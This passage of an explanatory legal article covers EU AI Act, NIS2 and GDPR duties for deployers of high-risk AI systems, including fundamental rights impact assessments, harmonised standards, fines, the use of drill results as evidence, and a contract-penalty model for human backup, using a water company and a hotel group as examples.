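Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before first using it, and to send the result to the market surveillance authority. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

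The article exempts critical infrastructure systems, so the water company does not need an assessment for its pump software. The hotel group does not need one either, because it provides no public service and recruitment is not credit or insurance. But if the water company bought the same ranking software, it probably would need one, since supplying water is a public service. (The hotel group will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR.)

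The assessment has six parts. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to those people, its human oversight measures, and what it will do if the risks materialise. Article 27(1)(e) requires "a description of the implementation of human oversight measures" in line with the provider's instructions, but not evidence that the measures work. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, describes the exercise as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements.

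The Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment on 16 November 2026. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the template follows the structure of Article 27(1), so its questions on oversight build on the description required by point (e). The draft comes with an explanatory notice and is open for public comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version.

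A description can still contain evidence. For example, it can state that the recruiter reads the top 30 applications and a random 20 of the rest, caught 47 of 59 planted errors in the last test, and may switch the ranking off without asking anyone. That is far more informative than "a trained recruiter reviews the results", which would satisfy a lenient reader.

The July 2026 amendment made the assessment easier to combine with the data protection assessment under the GDPR. The earlier wording, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, said that the new assessment "shall complement" the GDPR one. A deployer may now refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them in.

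### What a harmonised standard can do for a deployer

A system that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, but an authority can still rebut the presumption with evidence.

The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. The first to reach the Official Journal was EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers, which the Commission announced on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Its draft had failed to get the required level of approval only months earlier, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), so a failed vote need not delay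 a standard for years.

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. It was still in development in October 2026, so nobody can yet rely on it for a presumption of conformity. Outsiders also struggle to follow the work. In late November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Ombudswoman had asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies develop these texts.

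Even a finished standard would not give a deployer a presumption that its overseers are competent. The presumption covers the design requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, while the duty to assign competent people is in Article 26. The pump software could meet the standard even if the only person at the desk that night has never used the stop control.

The standard would help a deployer indirectly. The water company could make conformity a condition of purchase and ask which parts of the standard the provider applied. It should then receive better instructions, which make it easier to train and test the operators. This matters most when the provider has built its system on another company's model and lacks information itself, a gap Punzi and colleagues also find in recruitment software.

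The Commission has also promised guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, but as of early December 2026 they do not appear to have been published. A deployer preparing for December 2027 has to work from the text of Article 26 and whatever its provider tells it.

### Who inspects

Under the AI Act, the market surveillance authority can demand documents from a deployer and inspect its premises unannounced. Anyone who believes an organisation has broken the Act, including a rejected job applicant, can complain to this authority. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain the documents and ask the authority to test the system.

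The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems itself, mainly those whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on. Its enforcement procedures are still in draft, and the Future of Life Institute commented on them in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

NIS2 has separate supervisors, and how closely they monitor an organisation depends on whether it is classed as essential or important. They can inspect and audit an essential entity, such as the water company, without suspecting a breach. For an important entity, they act only once they have evidence or another indication that it is not complying. In both cases they can ask for proof that the organisation carries out its security policies. That proof could include the results of continuity drills.

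### The maximum fines

The first figure in each cell is a fixed amount, and the second is a share of the organisation's worldwide annual turnover. The higher of the two is the maximum.

| Law | Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 99 | A deployer's duties under Article 26 | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority's request | €7.5 million or 1% |
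| NIS2, Article 34 | Security measures or incident reports, essential entity | At least €10 million or 2% |
| NIS2, Article 34 | Security measures or incident reports, important entity | At least €7 million or 1.4% |
| GDPR, Article 83 | The rule on automated decisions in Article 22 | €20 million or 4% |

"At least" means that a member state may set its maximum higher than this but not lower. Under the AI Act, the lower of the two figures applies to small and medium-sized companies. The Commission's proposal for the July 2026 amendment extended this to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover. The water company, with 600 employees, should check whether it qualifies under the amended Article 99. If it qualifies and its turnover is €120 million, its maximum fine for a breach of Article 26 would fall from €15 million to €3.6 million.

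The hotel group's largest exposure is under the GDPR, because rejecting applicants whose files nobody opened may count as an unlawful automated decision.

The maximum fines in Article 99 of the AI Act apply to breaches of Article 26 but not to the impact assessment required by Article 27. Those in Article 34 of NIS2 apply to breaches of the security and reporting duties but not to the board's duties in Article 20. Member states set the penalties for a missing impact assessment or an untrained board, so these penalties vary by country. Member states also decide whether and how far public bodies can be fined.

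The events of that night at the water company could lead to fines under both laws. The AI Act does not forbid this, but it requires an authority setting a fine under the Act to consider any fine another authority has already imposed for the same conduct.

People whose homes flooded could claim damages from the water company under national law, on top of any fines. They might also sue the software's maker under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive makes such claims easier by requiring companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, letting a court presume that a product was defective. A proposed directive on AI liability would have helped claimants too, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025, as Bauer notes.

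### What NIS2 allows against managers

Under NIS2, if an essential entity ignores warnings and orders, the supervisor sets a deadline. If the entity misses it, the supervisor can ask the competent body or court to temporarily bar the chief executive or legal representative from managing the entity. The ban ends when the entity has done what the supervisor required. This power does not extend to important entities or public administration.

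The ban is a last resort against an organisation that refuses to correct a known problem, so a director does not lose the job because one operator responded too slowly on one occasion. Separately, member states must make it possible to hold people who represent or control an entity liable if they breach their duty to ensure that it complies.

The AI Act has no comparable ban. Under the Act, the organisation that uses the system pays any fine for a deployer's breach, so an overseer employed by the water company would not have to pay one. She may still face consequences under national employment, civil or criminal law.

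### Is a failed drill evidence of a breach?

Suppose the water company's drill log shows that two of 20 operators' responses missed the 15-minute window. Its lawyer may worry that an authority could use the log against the company, and neither law exempts internal test results from disclosure. Deployers must cooperate with the authorities, and a misleading answer carries its own fine.

A failed drill can be evidence of a breach. If an operator cannot find the stop control, she probably lacked the necessary competence or training on every earlier shift too. One slow response by a normally capable operator is much weaker evidence. A failed drill before the system goes into service shows no breach of Article 26, since the company is not yet using the system.

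The log can also be evidence of diligence. When setting a fine under the AI Act, authorities must consider whether the organisation acted intentionally or negligently, what technical and organisational measures it had taken, and what it did to limit the harm. NIS2 has similar criteria. A company has a good record on all of these points if it found the delay on Monday, told operators by Tuesday that they need no approval, and repeated the drill the following week. If it only filed the result, it is worse off than before the drill because it can no longer say that it did not know about the delay.

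The lawyer might then advise against testing. That would be bad advice for the water company, because NIS2 requires it to assess whether its security measures work. The argument is stronger for the hotel group, which has no such duty. But the hotel group would still have to answer if an authority or a court asked how it knew that its recruiter could do the job. Uber lost its case in Amsterdam partly because it could not explain what qualified its reviewers.

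The report on a failed drill should state the cause, the correction, who approved it and when the company will test again. The company can deal with an unclear mandate internally, but a stop control that does not work is a product fault. The company should tell the provider about it at once and will usually have to suspend the system as well.

### Contract penalties and a capability that clients cannot see

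A deployer may also depend on people at another company. The water company might pay its provider to keep engineers on call who can run the network when the software fails. The water company cannot easily tell whether those engineers still have the skill, and they get less practice the better the software works.

Bauer models this problem in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, which examines how large a contractual penalty the courts would have to enforce before a supplier's promise of human backup became believable. The paper does not cover regulatory fines or model how an individual overseer behaves.

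Suppose a failure costs the client €100,000. If the client could prove only 85% of failures, a penalty of €100,000 would not fully compensate it on average. Shared technology makes this worse. If the supplier's work and the check on it rely on the same AI model, the check will tend to miss the same errors. The required penalty, as a multiple of the loss, is

required multiple = 1 / (*p* × (1 − *s*))

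where *p* is the chance of proving a failure when the check is independent, and *s* is the share of that chance lost through the common model. With *p* = 0.85 and *s* = 0.4, the multiple is 1.96, so the penalty would have to be about €196,000. A court that enforces only the actual loss would make such a promise worthless as a signal, and in the model suppliers then stop maintaining the backup.

English courts can enforce a higher penalty if it protects a "legitimate interest" and is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer assumes that a court would recognise human backup as such an interest only where penalty clauses can actually make it believable. Whether they can depends on what the parties expect courts to enforce, so the expectation feeds back on itself:

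next expected multiple = 1 + *u* × *F*(*m*)

Here *m* is the multiple that the parties currently expect, *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which that multiple would be high enough, and *u* is the most that courts would add to the actual loss. Bauer sets *u* at 3 for England. If the parties expect a multiple of 2.5, it is high enough in about 77% of cases, and the next expectation rises to 3.3. If they expect 1.5, it is high enough in only 1% of cases, and the next expectation falls to 1.03. Expectations above 1.77 climb to 4, while those below it fall to plain compensation. A long enough loss of insurance cover can push a market below 1.77, and restoring the cover does not bring it back.

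The central assumption is that human backup for AI is a legitimate interest, but Bauer acknowledges that no known judgment has decided this. The English figure comes from a single line of cases about default interest, in which courts upheld a rate four times the normal one. Bauer chose the other values for plausibility and did not estimate them from data. Companies can also write contracts that avoid the rule, for instance by agreeing a lower price for a service without backup. A computer has checked part of the mathematics, but this does not show that the legal assumption is true. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, an interest the paper discloses.

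The model also assumes, too pessimistically, that nobody can observe the capability directly. Bauer writes that a regulator can verify it no better than a client can, and that anyone can observe only procedure, but drills and planted errors measure capability, if imperfectly. The water company would do better with a contractual right to call the engineers at 3 a.m. and time their response than with a large penalty that a court might reduce.

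### Evidence for each legal word

The AI Act does not prescribe how a deployer must prove competence, training, authority, support or effective oversight. The middle column of the table lists legal duties, and the last column lists good practice, although NIS2 requires the water company to do some form of testing and continuity planning.

| Legal word | Required by law | Good practice: evidence that would show it |
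|---|---|---|
| **Competence** | Each overseer has the competence necessary for this system | Catch rate and false override rate on planted errors, for each important kind of fault |
| **Training** | Each overseer has the necessary training. NIS2 adds cybersecurity training for staff and training for the board | Dated records of what the course covered and which software version it dealt with, and a practical test afterwards |
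| **Authority** | Each overseer has the necessary authority | A written mandate that overseers can explain in their own words, a drill in which they stop the system without asking, and real cases in which they changed an outcome |
| **Support** | Each overseer has the necessary support | Staffing and workload figures, technical help that answers at night, and appraisals showing that needless stops did not harm anyone's career |
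| **Effective** | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the deployer follows the instructions | Slow response times, such as the 95th percentile, that fit inside the shortest intervention window, and catch rates measured at a normal workload |
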